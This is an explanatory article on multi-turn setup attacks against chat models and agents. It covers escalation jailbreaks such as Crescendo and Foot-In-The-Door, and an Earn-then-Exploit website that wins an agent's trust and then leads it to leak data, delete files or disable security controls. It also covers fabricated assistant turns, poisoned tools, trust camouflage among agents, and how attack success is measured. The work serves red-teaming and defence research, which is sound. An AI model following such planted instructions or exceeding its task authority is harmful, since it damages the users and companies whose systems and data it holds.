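# Multi-turn setup attacks on chat agents: how early turns prepare later failures

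## What a multi-turn setup attack is

A multi-turn setup attack is an attempt to get harmful behaviour out of an AI system by using earlier steps to make that behaviour more likely. A chatbot will often refuse an outright request for instructions that its developer has forbidden, but a user may get further by first spending several messages on related, acceptable subjects. Most research on these attacks uses the term "multi-turn jailbreaks", a jailbreak being any technique that makes a language model produce what its safety training should have prevented. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. For these models, the preparation can also be in a page that the agent opened or a note that it saved a week earlier.

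### What the model reads

A chat model keeps no memory of the conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies, and produces the next reply from that text. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full history every time. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so that developers send only the new message. The model still works from the old text, so OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as input again at each turn.

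Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}). The reply r at turn t is what the model M produces for the new message q, given the history H of all earlier messages and replies. So whatever the model conceded at turn 3 is part of its input at turn 4. The history is just text, and whoever assembles the request can write it. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, earlier replies in the transcript need not have come from the model. Users of ordinary chat apps normally can't write the history directly.

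The transcript has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 (about 500 pages) for its others. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the product can summarise earlier messages when a chat nears the limit. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that developers can also have old tool results removed before the text reaches the model, while their own copy of the conversation stays complete. The stored transcript can therefore differ from the text that the model read, which makes failures harder to reconstruct. A summary might omit the preparation, or keep it but omit the caveats around it.

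When an agent searches the web, opens an email or runs a program, the result is added to the transcript alongside the user's messages. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) lists tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages as the content that accumulates over a long task. Many agents also have a memory that they write to in one session and read in another. Even if an agent has no memory, a developer can carry an old conversation, including tool outputs, into a new session. An agent's "early turns" may therefore include a document that it read an hour ago and that nobody in the conversation wrote.

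### Two parts and two kinds of attacker

The setup phase consists of early turns or events that make a later request more likely to succeed. The exploitation step is the later request or instruction that relies on this preparation. The replies in between can be entirely harmless. According to Zhang and colleagues, early turns may establish a context, collect related information or make the model more cooperative, and the harmful aim becomes clear only once enough has accumulated. The preparation can be earned trust, small escalating requests, a false account of earlier turns, a planted memory or a slow drift away from an agent's assigned goal.

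Sometimes the attacker is the user, who sees every reply and adapts. The user wants the output, and the harm mostly falls on somebody else. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, formalises the process as a loop in which the attacker revises a strategy, sends a query and reads the reply. The attack succeeds if a judge's score for the output reaches a set threshold within the allowed number of turns.

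The other attacker is an outsider who never joins the conversation but controls something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. Hiding instructions in such material is called indirect prompt injection. These instructions can take over a session that contains no attacker turns; *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites earlier work by Greshake and colleagues on this point. The user is usually the victim, since the agent holds the user's passwords, files and permissions. The outsider needs no cooperation from the user, but often cannot see how the agent responded and so has less chance to adapt. Figures for one kind of attacker do not apply to the other. Li and colleagues, for instance, included prompt-injection studies in their review only if the studies tested a jailbreak outcome, so the review mostly covers hostile users.

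### The setup effect

That a model failed at the end of a long conversation does not show that the conversation made it fail. It might have given the same answer to the same request on the first turn. The quantity of interest is a difference:

Setup effect = P(failure | history, request) − P(failure | no history, request)

In an invented example, a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time when the request arrives with no history, and 40% of the time when it follows the attacker's preparation. The setup effect is 35 percentage points. The experimenters also test the request after neutral filler of equal length, such as a chat about gardening, and the model complies 12% of the time. Length alone then explains 7 of the 35 points (12 minus 5), and the content of the preparation explains the other 28 (40 minus 12). Without the filler condition, the experimenters could not separate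 the effect of the attack's content from the model becoming less reliable as its input grows.

The baseline is hard to build because the last message of a real attack often depends on earlier turns ("now expand the second point"). Sent alone, it contains no harmful request, or no request at all. The experimenter has to restate the request so that it stands by itself, and the new version may be blunter and easier to refuse, which would inflate the measured effect. The total effect also doesn't show which turns contributed to it. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) could on average delete about half of the attacker's messages from successful attacks and still recover the same progress.

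### Success rates and judges

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program or, increasingly, another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate is really the share of goals met, where a goal is one harmful request, and that studies differ in what they count as meeting it. Some score a single reply to each request, while others count a request as a success if any one of many tries worked. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. One study they examined used 392 tries, enough to turn a 1% chance per try into a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023,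 fifty times each with a setting that made its replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on that model, though with a different judge.

Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in multi-turn attacks. They tested X-Teaming, an attack that can restart with a new strategy, against GPT-5 (August 2025). With up to 50 exchanges per goal, it succeeded on 56.6% of goals. With at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts, the rate was 31.8%.

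The choice of judge can matter even more. On GPT-4o (2024), an escalation attack called Foot-In-The-Door scored 86.8% with its inventors' judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, the figure fell to 17.6%. Crescendo, another escalation attack, fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

Some judges flag too many replies as jailbreaks, and others flag far too few. *JailMeter* (2026) describes one that caught 98.63% of real jailbreaks, but only 29.09% of the replies it flagged were actually jailbreaks, because it tended to count any affirmative-sounding answer as one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three language-model judges with human votes on 596 replies. The judges caught between 6% and 65% of the replies the humans had marked as harmful.

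Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe replies, a true failure rate α is measured as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). If both shares are the same in the two conditions, the measured setup effect is the true effect multiplied by (TPR − FPR). A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe replies would thus measure the invented 35-point effect as 21 points. If a long transcript makes the judge more likely to flag a reply as a failure, it will show a setup effect where none exists, so a careful study checks its judge against human judgments separately for short and long conversations.

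### Failure per turn and failure at least once

A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. To tell whether the model is weakening, we should measure the risk of failure at each turn given that nothing has gone wrong yet, which statisticians call the hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this measure to conversations in which users keep challenging a model's answers. If the hazard is a constant 2%, about 64% of 50-turn conversations will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.98^50), even though the model is no weaker at the fiftieth turn than at the first. More generally, *TRACE* (2026) states that if the hazard never drops below p, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T.

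The risk of failure need not stay constant during a conversation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of consistency, not safety, in which agents had to keep waiting and not eat for about twenty simulated minutes. The risk stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini (2024), spiked in the first few minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025), and rose early and again near the end for Llama 3.1 8B (2024). All three patterns can produce the same share of conversations with at least one failure, so that share alone cannot show whether a model got worse as the conversation went on.

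Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, measured both quantities. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to self-medicate and keeps asking for help with it. They ran these on eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with physicians on 94.3% of a checked sample. It marked 26.4% of replies unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If the three turns had failed independently at those rates, about 87% of conversations would have contained one. The actual figure is lower because unsafe replies tend to occur in the same conversations.

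The study did not measure a setup effect, although the rise from 26.4% to 63.0% looks like one. The second message asked a different question from the first, and the study did not test it on its own. Without the first message, a question about what doctors usually prescribe might deserve a plain answer. Answering it counts as a failure here because the user has already said what the answer is for.

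### Three hard cases

A user might spend forty minutes getting sincere help with a painful break-up, then grow angry and ask how to get into the other person's phone. The user didn't plan this, but the friendly exchange may have made the model more likely to comply. Under the definition above, this is a setup effect, because the formula has no term for intent, but it isn't an attack. (Li and colleagues' loop starts with an attacker who already has a harmful objective, so it excludes this user.) The distinction matters for assigning blame but makes almost no difference to the model, because someone who planned the attack could have produced the same transcript.

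Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts is not by itself a setup attack. The attacker asks innocent questions, gets proper answers and combines them outside the chat. The model would have answered each question just as readily with no history, so the setup effect is zero. In the variant that Li and colleagues call session-splitting, the parts go to separate conversations, so there is no shared history that could have an effect. They still class both as multi-turn jailbreaks, which is reasonable because the harm is real and a filter that inspects single messages will miss it. Splitting becomes a setup attack only if the early answers make a later refusal less likely, for example if the model supplies a last piece that it would have refused without the earlier turns, or combines the answers itself.

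Plain repetition is the hardest of the three to classify. When a refused request eventually works, the earlier attempts may have weakened the model's resistance, or the attacker may simply have had more chances to succeed. Li and colleagues compared a single direct request with a run of slightly reworded retries on four models from 2024. Success went from 34% to 37% on Llama 3, from 43% to 45% on DeepSeek-V3, from 12% to 18% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Llama 3.3 70B. Two independent tries at 12% each would already give about 23%, so the GPT-4o result is not evidence that earlier refusals weakened the model's resistance. It doesn't rule that out either, because the 12% average could come from a few requests that nearly always work and many that never do, in which case independent retries would add almost nothing. A cleaner test would send the same request ten times within one conversation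 and once in each of ten fresh ones. If the single conversation produced at least one success more often than the ten fresh ones did, the earlier refusals would have acted as a setup phase. If the rates were equal, repetition would have helped only by giving the attacker more tries.

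## Trust earned early and exploited later

Trust priming is a setup attack in which the attacker first gives real help, or otherwise behaves credibly, so that the target later accepts a harmful instruction from the same source. Long-running frauds against people can work this way, as when a fake adviser gives good tips for weeks and then asks for the client's bank password. A website can do the same to an AI agent by giving it instructions that work five times in a row and then a harmful one.

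Gradual escalation moves from acceptable requests to a harmful one in small steps. Trust priming doesn't need these steps, because the source may make no requests until the end and then make a large one. The two can overlap, since an agent usually takes a website's help by following the site's instructions. After five harmless instructions, a sixth may succeed because the site has been right so far, or just because it continues the pattern.

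An attacker can also claim authority without having done anything to support the claim. Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, its label for what it assessed to be a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A small number of the attempts succeeded. According to the report, the operators told the model, without backing up the claim, that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and they divided the work into small tasks that looked routine. A long run of these tasks may have made the story more believable, but an incident report can't show whether it did, because nobody tested the later requests without the earlier ones.

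### What trust can mean for a model

Here, a model trusts a source if it relies on the source more after the source has been right, whether or not it has any feeling about the source. The source's track record exists only as text in the transcript, such as five instructions, each followed by a check that passed.

Asking a model how much it trusts a source is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired two copies of the same model and tried to make one trust the other. They used GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2025). In some runs the two copies made friendly conversation for three rounds, and in others the researchers inserted a prewritten conversation. They could also describe a long-standing relationship in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives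 a model.

The researchers then measured trust with an 18-question psychological questionnaire, 36 investment games, and a persuasion test. In the persuasion test, one copy tried to talk the other out of its answer to a contentious question, such as which of two politicians had done more good. The counter-argument was identical with and without the trust-building, so any difference came from what preceded it. All the trust-building methods made the models significantly easier to persuade.

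The three measures gave conflicting results, however. DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed after friendly conversation, yet it became especially easy to persuade. In investment games with larger sums, it handed over less money than before. Buyl and colleagues found that, across the different ways of building trust, the correlations between the questionnaire, the games and the persuasion test were either weak or strongly negative. A developer who checked an agent's safety by asking whether it trusted a stranger would therefore learn little about whether the stranger could persuade it.

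None of this trust was earned, since, as the researchers note, the trusting model had no way to verify whether the other had ever helped it. They also compared friendly conversation with no conversation, rather than with a neutral one of the same length. Any changed answer counted as persuasion, so a preamble that merely made answers less stable would have looked like trust. A system prompt that identified the other party only as an AI worked clearly less well than one that described a relationship, which is some evidence that the content mattered. The study is good evidence that friendly context can make a model easier to sway, but it doesn't test whether a record of accurate help does the same.

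### The Earn-then-Exploit experiments

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call Earn-then-Exploit, in which the source really does earn its track record. The attacker controls a public website but has no access to the victim company. The company's coding agent, which can operate internal systems, receives an ordinary task, searches the web for guidance and finds the site. The site gives five pieces of working help, each of which the agent can check immediately. A sixth page then presents a harmful action as one more step in the task.

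The researchers built 56 simulated workplaces by combining eight kinds of work, such as IT operations and personnel records, with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting files or switching off a security control. The agent's instructions were neutral and never mentioned the site. The agent could finish every task without taking the harmful action. An attack counted as successful only if the company's simulated server recorded the harmful change, so the results don't depend on a language-model judge or on the agent's account of what it did.

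The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 workplaces (85.7%) against Codex running GPT-5.5, 38 (67.9%) against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, and 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus, a mean of 71.4% across the three 2026 systems. When the site gave help without a harmful instruction, none of the agents took the harmful action.

These rates somewhat favor the attacker, because Xu and colleagues allowed up to two tries per workplace and required only one to succeed. If the tries were independent, Codex's rate for a single try was between 62% and 86%. It would be 62% if all the workplaces were equally vulnerable, and 86% if the attack always worked in some and never in the others.

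Four existing prompt-injection attacks averaged between 19.6% and 32.1% on the same tasks. That comparison is weak evidence about trust, because the older attacks gave no help first and their instructions also fitted the task less closely. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers varied the number of helpful steps from zero to five for their own attack and for two of the older ones, EIA (which adapts its instruction to the page) and EVA (which refines its instruction by trial and error).

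| Attack | Codex, no help | Codex, five helpful steps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five helpful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Five helpful steps beforehand raised the success rate of Earn-then-Exploit by about 61 percentage points on Codex and 30 on ZCode. Success also rose in the other four comparisons, so the effect isn't limited to one attack. On ZCode, the increase was roughly 30 points whichever attack followed. On Codex, it was only 9 points for EIA, which suggests that the helpful steps mattered there mainly when the last instruction looked like a continuation of them.

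It is less clear that trust in the source caused the increase. The experiment had no control in which the agent read five pages of equal length that offered no help, so some of the effect could come from the longer transcript. Some could also come from momentum, since an agent that has just completed five steps of a procedure may simply go on to the next. The request without any earlier help is also an awkward baseline, because an instruction presented as the next step makes less sense when no steps came before it.

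A better test of trust would have one site give the five pieces of help and an unrelated site give the harmful instruction. If the attack's success rate fell back towards 25%, the agent would be relying on that particular source. If it stayed near 86%, the explanation would have to be momentum or length. Xu and colleagues claim only "trust-like" behaviour and say they haven't shown how a model represents trust internally. That is a fair reading of their data, although even the behavioural claim needs the two-site test.

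#### How much the helpful steps do alone

The researchers also removed parts of the final page one at a time: its appeal to policy, its offer of a shortcut, its warning of a loss, its urgency and its official-looking branding. On Codex, the success rate fell from 85.7% to 12.5% without the appeal to policy, and to between 18% and 29% without any one of the others. On ZCode, it fell from 67.9% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the part removed.

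Against Codex, the complete final page with no preceding help succeeded in 25% of workplaces. With the help but without one element of the final page, success was about the same or lower. The five honest pages therefore gained the attacker almost nothing against Codex unless the final page was complete. An incomplete page worked more often against ZCode. Neither result fits the idea that each helpful act adds a fixed amount of trust that the attacker can use for anything.

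Success also seemed to depend on the kind of harm. All 24 attempts to make an agent send an unauthorised statement in the company's name succeeded, compared with 13 of 24 attempts to obtain unauthorised permissions. These figures may be unreliable, because according to the paper's commentary on individual agents, ZCode resisted unauthorised statements in almost all cases, which contradicts the 24 out of 24.

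Attacks on ZCode succeeded 25.0% of the time when it ran the older GLM-5.1 and 67.9% of the time when it ran GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers observed that GLM-5.1 did more of its own checking and rejected suspicious actions more often, while the newer model completed steps quickly. They conclude that newer and more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, particularly since "Flash" usually marks a lighter and faster version.

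To test whether an agent would find such a site, the researchers put the helpful pages for all 56 tasks on the public web, without the harmful instruction, and let ZCode search with Bing. It found the right page in 46 cases and used it in 43. In the other ten, similarly titled pages ranked higher. The researchers take this as confirmation that the attack works on the public web, but they tested only whether the agent would find and use the helpful pages, not whether it would follow the harmful instruction. The attacker also needs to know in advance how the company does the task and what its agent will search for, so the method suits targeted fraud better than mass fraud.

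### Where the inference fails

An agent that falls for this attack acts roughly as if it had reasoned that the source has been right five times, so it is probably right that the task requires a further step, and the agent should take that step. Much of this reasoning is sound, and an agent that ignored a source's record would be worse at its job.

A source's past accuracy is evidence that it is reliable, but poor evidence that it is honest, because a competent fraudster will be just as accurate during the setup phase as an honest expert. Suppose that of 100 websites, 60 are honest and competent and give correct help 95% of the time, 39 are careless and are right half the time, and one is run by an attacker who is always right until the attack. After a site gives five correct answers, the chance that it is honest and competent rises from 60% to about 95%. The chance that it belongs to the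 attacker also rises, from 1% to about 2%, because five correct answers rule out most of the careless sites but not the attacker's.

The attacker also chooses what to be right about. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the agent could verify all five pieces of help locally, but it could not verify the sixth page's claims about deadlines and consequences. A source's accuracy on questions the agent can check is weaker evidence of its accuracy on questions the agent can't check, especially when the source knows which are which.

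The rise from 25% to 85.7% suggests, with the reservations above, that agents use a source's record when deciding how much to rely on it. Xu and colleagues also cite a study of 19 models by Plebe (2026), in which the more capable models adjusted their reliance to signs of competence and the weaker ones trusted too much. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading tool results did worse than agents given no results, which suggests that agents rely on sources even when the record is bad. If agents rely on whatever they are given, some of the reliance that looks earned was there from the start, which may be why the attack worked in a quarter or more of the workplaces without any trust being built first.

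The reasoning fails most clearly at the last step, because being reliable about facts gives a source no authority over actions. An accountant who has correctly explained five tax rules still can't approve a payment from the client's account. Even if the website had been right that a further step was necessary, it would be the company's decision whether to grant a permission or delete an archive. Xu and colleagues propose a defence based on this distinction, called action-authorization separation.

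A serious objection is that agents are supposed to act on what they read. A user who asks an agent to connect two systems expects it to look up the instructions and follow them, and the first five pages in the experiment also contained instructions for tasks such as installing or configuring software. The user never approved those steps one by one, but by setting the task gave the agent some authority to do whatever the task reasonably required. The agent has to work out how far that authority extends. Most of the harmful actions in the study, such as disabling an executive's login protection or exporting the full employee database, were well outside it. Real cases will often be less clear, and an agent that demanded explicit permission for every step would be safe but not very useful.

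### Tools and service agents

A tool can earn trust the same way a website can. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "cognitive poisoning", in which a malicious tool behaves plausibly while an agent tries it out and turns harmful only when the agent's final call meets a hidden condition. The paper's benchmark contains 1,970 harmful and matched safe episodes. Each episode has three trial calls followed by a proposed final call, which a guard program must decide whether to allow.

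The benchmark scores guards, so it doesn't measure how often an agent came to trust a tool because of the earlier replies. In one of its side experiments, GPT-5.4 trusted unfamiliar tools less after more experience of them. Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the model records of varying numbers of trial calls for 170 episodes. After one or two trial calls, it allowed every action, harmful or not. After three, it blocked 56% of the harmful actions and 29% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was highest after six.

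This is probably because these tools left evidence in the record. In the paper's worked example, two of the three trial replies reported an inconsistency in the data, so a longer record contained more evidence against the tool. The Earn-then-Exploit website left no such evidence, because its help was genuine. A long record helps the defender if the attacker's early behaviour is slightly off, but otherwise it helps the attacker. GPT-5.4 used the evidence badly even when there was some. Given the full record on the main benchmark, it blocked 78% of harmful calls but also 80% of harmless ones.

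The source can also be another agent. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), a benchmark of conversations between agents, has a user's assistant deal with a service provider's agent to plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance. The provider's agent cooperates on the task while also trying to extract private information or cause unwanted actions. Of the benchmark's 864 attacks, 611 target privacy and 253 target security. The security attacks include persuading the assistant to cancel a user's medical appointments or to buy unnecessary extras.

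On the travel tasks, privacy attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash (all 2025). Security attacks succeeded 55.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 4.4% against Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded by comparing the conversation with a prepared list of private details and forbidden actions. A human check of 120 of its decisions found two errors. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead lowered GPT-5's privacy figure to 81.6% and had little effect on most of the other figures.

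The harmful request in these attacks typically came at the second or third turn, after the two agents had made progress together. This looks like trust priming, but Gomaa and colleagues did not test the same requests at the start of a conversation, so the effect of the earlier turns is unknown. Their results suggest that a request's relevance to the task matters a lot. When Claude Sonnet 4 arranged insurance, it gave away 94% of the targeted details that would have been useful to the task in a less specific form, and 58% of the unrelated ones. An assistant might well overshare relevant details even with a provider it had never dealt with before. Relevance can't explain the leaks of unrelated details, but earlier cooperation might.

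### Trust camouflage

Designers of multi-agent systems may want to keep a record of each agent's conduct and rely more on agents with good records. This reduces the damage from careless agents, but a patient attacker can exploit it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, use the term "trust camouflage" for an agent that behaves well to build up a good record and then misuses it.

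The idea is older than language models. *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019) analysed "camouflage" participants, who provide honest service part of the time to collect good ratings. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) lists several related attacks, including the "on-off" attack, in which an agent alternates between good and bad service to keep its reputation from falling too far.

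An attacker can also exploit a reputation that another agent has earned. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), an attacker can place instructions in the output of a low-reputation agent and wait for a high-reputation agent to include them in its own analysis. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that risk increased with trust between agents across 1,488 interaction chains, but the experimenters set the level of trust directly, so the result doesn't show how agents come to trust one another.

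He and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. A filter checks every message for six faults: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. It detects these faults from a language model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the text) as the model reads the message. The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent if the filter has flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In tests with agents running Llama 3.1 8B (2024), this rule identified every malicious agent and no innocent ones.

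Those tests used four attacks that persistently corrupted messages. In an appendix on how attackers might adapt, the researchers argue that their system would cope with trust camouflage, but they did not test this. The removal rule on its own looks weak against trust camouflage. Suppose an agent sends one message per query, behaves well for 20 queries and then turns hostile. Even if the filter flags every bad message, the agent's rate of flagged messages passes 80% only with the 17th bad message. An agent that misbehaves in every second query would never reach the threshold.

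The message filter is a better defense because it evaluates each message separately, regardless of the sender's past conduct. In most of the tests it caught around 80% to 90% of malicious messages, and it would apply the same checks to messages from a camouflaged agent. But its six criteria don't include whether a request is authorized. A request to send the customer database to an outside address can be accurate, logical, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. The Earn-then-Exploit experiments used a website designed to produce roughly this kind of request, and nobody has yet tested the filter on those requests.

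*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) tested this pattern in a reputation system for companies rather than language models. It simulated companies in a chip supply chain that behaved honestly for 500,000 transactions and then dishonestly for another 500,000. Their reputations eventually fell to where they would have been had the companies cheated from the start, and the paper concludes that the strategy brings no long-term advantage. That is reassuring for a market with a million small transactions, but an attacker who needs a coding agent to delete just one archive still succeeds if it loses its reputation afterwards.

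## Small requests that lead to larger ones

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with requests that almost anyone would grant and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. Psychologists have studied a similar tactic in people since the 1960s and call it the foot-in-the-door effect. Gradual escalation depends on what the target has already done for the source, whereas trust priming depends on what the source has done for the target.

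### The effect in people

In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners to display a large, unattractive road-safety billboard in their yards for a week. According to a psychology textbook from W. W. Norton, 17% agreed when this was the first request. The researchers first asked another group to display a three-inch sign about safe driving in a window. Two weeks later, 76% of that group agreed to the billboard.

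The textbook adds that virtually everyone in the second group accepted the small sign. If many had refused, dropping them would have skewed Freedman and Fraser's comparison, because the remaining people would have been unusually obliging from the start.

Later research found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of everyone asked says yes, this corresponds to about 58.5% agreement with the small request first and 41.5% without it. The billboard result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, assuming equal groups. The tactic needed a prosocial topic to work. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, which repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine, nobody has reproduced Freedman and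 Fraser's effect size. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

The comparison with language models is only an analogy. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the human effect to a mix of six processes, including commitment, a wish to be consistent, and self-perception (people who have done a favour may start to see themselves as helpful). These processes can outlast the first request by weeks. A model has only the transcript, so deleting the early turns deletes their effect. The attacks on models also end in harmful requests rather than prosocial ones.

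Refusals may also affect people and models differently. Dillard and colleagues found that people become slightly more likely to grant a moderate request if they have just refused a huge one. The experiments below suggest that a model that has already refused tends to be more likely to refuse again.

### Crescendo and its successors

In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, a well-known escalation attack. The attacker opens with harmless questions and leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. In early 2025, Weng and colleagues published a similar attack and named it Foot-In-The-Door after the psychological research.

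Published success rates for Crescendo vary widely, even on one model. On GPT-4o (2024), with requests from the standard HarmBench collection, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 46%, while *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62%. Both figures are lower than those in the MT-JailBench comparison described earlier. Newer attacks score higher, with X-Teaming reaching 94.3% in the same table as the 46% figure. Crescendo is not a good measure of how current models respond to escalation, even though it is well established, and the more useful work since 2024 has been on why such attacks succeed.

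### Earlier replies as examples

A language model is trained to continue text. If the transcript contains a mildly objectionable answer from the assistant, another answer of the same kind is a natural continuation. A model's mildly objectionable answer at turn 3 may therefore serve as an example for its answer at turn 4.

Miao and colleagues tested this by fabricating the earlier reply. They had an uncensored model reword each harmful request more mildly and write a mildly harmful answer to it. They then put both into the conversation history, as though the target model had already replied, and asked the target for more. On eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this attack succeeded for 78.8% of requests on average, with one conversation per request and GPT-4o as the judge. The reworded request without the fabricated answer or the follow-up succeeded 48.5%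 of the time.

The difference of about 30 points does not isolate the effect of the setup, because the final message also differed between the two conditions. The rewording had a large effect too, since the average fell to 57.2% when the researchers built the conversation from the original, blunter request.

Two variations give more evidence about the mechanism. In one, Miao and colleagues replaced the planted answer with a bare statement of agreement, and the success rate fell to 40.5%, lower than for the reworded request alone. If models were like people who feel bound by a commitment, agreement should have raised the success rate. However, the follow-up may have made less sense, since it asked for more of an answer that wasn't there. In the other variation, the researchers put the whole exchange into a single user message with no labels to show who had said what. The attack still succeeded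 74.8% of the time. The rate fell from 69% to 56% on Llama 3 8B but hardly changed on GPT-4.1.

For most of these models, it barely mattered whether the harmful text looked like the model's own words. They seem to have continued from the material itself rather than stayed consistent with an earlier decision. In a real escalation, though, an ordinary attacker must first get the model to write the mildly harmful reply, and the experiment leaves out this step.

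A refusal in the transcript can also serve as an example. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that reviewed 45 attacks) built a test framework called STAR. It gives the target a professional role and a softened version of the harmful request, then continues for up to seven turns while a helper model adjusts the questions. In one experiment they kept the final request the same and inserted a refusal earlier in the conversation. The refusal lowered compliance wherever they put it, and the effect was strongest when it came late or replaced the opening.

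This may partly explain why rewording a refused request gained so little in the retry experiment described earlier. It also qualifies STAR's headline results of 94.5% on GPT-4o and 74.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024). During those attacks, STAR replaced the target's refusals in the history with harmless replies, which chat users normally can't do.

### Intent spread over several messages

As with the split tasks described earlier, no single message in an escalation has to reveal the harmful aim, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may block none of them.

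*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters against STING, its multi-turn attack on agents. One was Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for detecting jailbreak attempts. When it checked each user message sent to Qwen3-Next (2025), the agent's score for harmful work fell by only 3.8% in English and by an average of 0.7% in six other languages. The other, OpenAI's moderation service, also checked the agent's replies and reduced the score by 10% on average.

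These results fit the idea that spreading intent across messages hides it from filters, but they don't prove it, because the main comparison doesn't include the same filters on harmful tasks sent in one message. Prompt Guard is designed to spot jailbreak techniques, so it might also miss a harmful request stated plainly in one message.

The explanation is also more convincing for filters than for models. A filter may see only one message, but the model reads the entire transcript. If it complies anyway, it must be giving too little weight to the earlier turns, or those turns have changed how it interprets the last one. Miao and colleagues blame safety training, which they think focuses on harmful questions and often overlooks unsafe content in the preceding dialogue.

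Li and colleagues tested how much STAR depended on the conversation history by removing it, so that every message arrived as if it were the first. On Llama 3 8B (2024), STAR's success rate fell by 25.5 points, from 94% to roughly 68%, a larger drop than when they removed any other component. Isolated prompts therefore seem to account for most of the failures for this attack and this model, although Li and colleagues conclude that multi-turn failure "cannot be attributed to isolated prompts". If the harmful intent had been spread so thinly that no message contained it, STAR should almost never have succeeded without the history.

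### The refusal signal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure how a conversation affects those internals. In earlier work, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal representation, meaning a particular pattern in the numbers the network computes as it processes text. When they suppressed this pattern, the models stopped refusing. If a conversation weakened it, the model might handle a harmful request like an ordinary one.

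Li and colleagues measured the pattern in Llama 3 8B. In the model's final layer, its strength was 2.35 for the original harmful request. Under STAR, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. The researchers describe a steady decline, but about 94% of the total fall happened at the first turn.

They also plotted the model's internal states on a map with a refusal region and a compliance region, following Arditi and colleagues and a 2025 study of multi-turn jailbreaks by Bullwinkel and colleagues. STAR moved the model from the refusal region to the compliance region in a single jump, then in small steps within the compliance region. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this means a successful attack doesn't need to wear the model down gradually. In this plot, the opening message, with its assigned role and softened wording, had already produced most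 of the shift.

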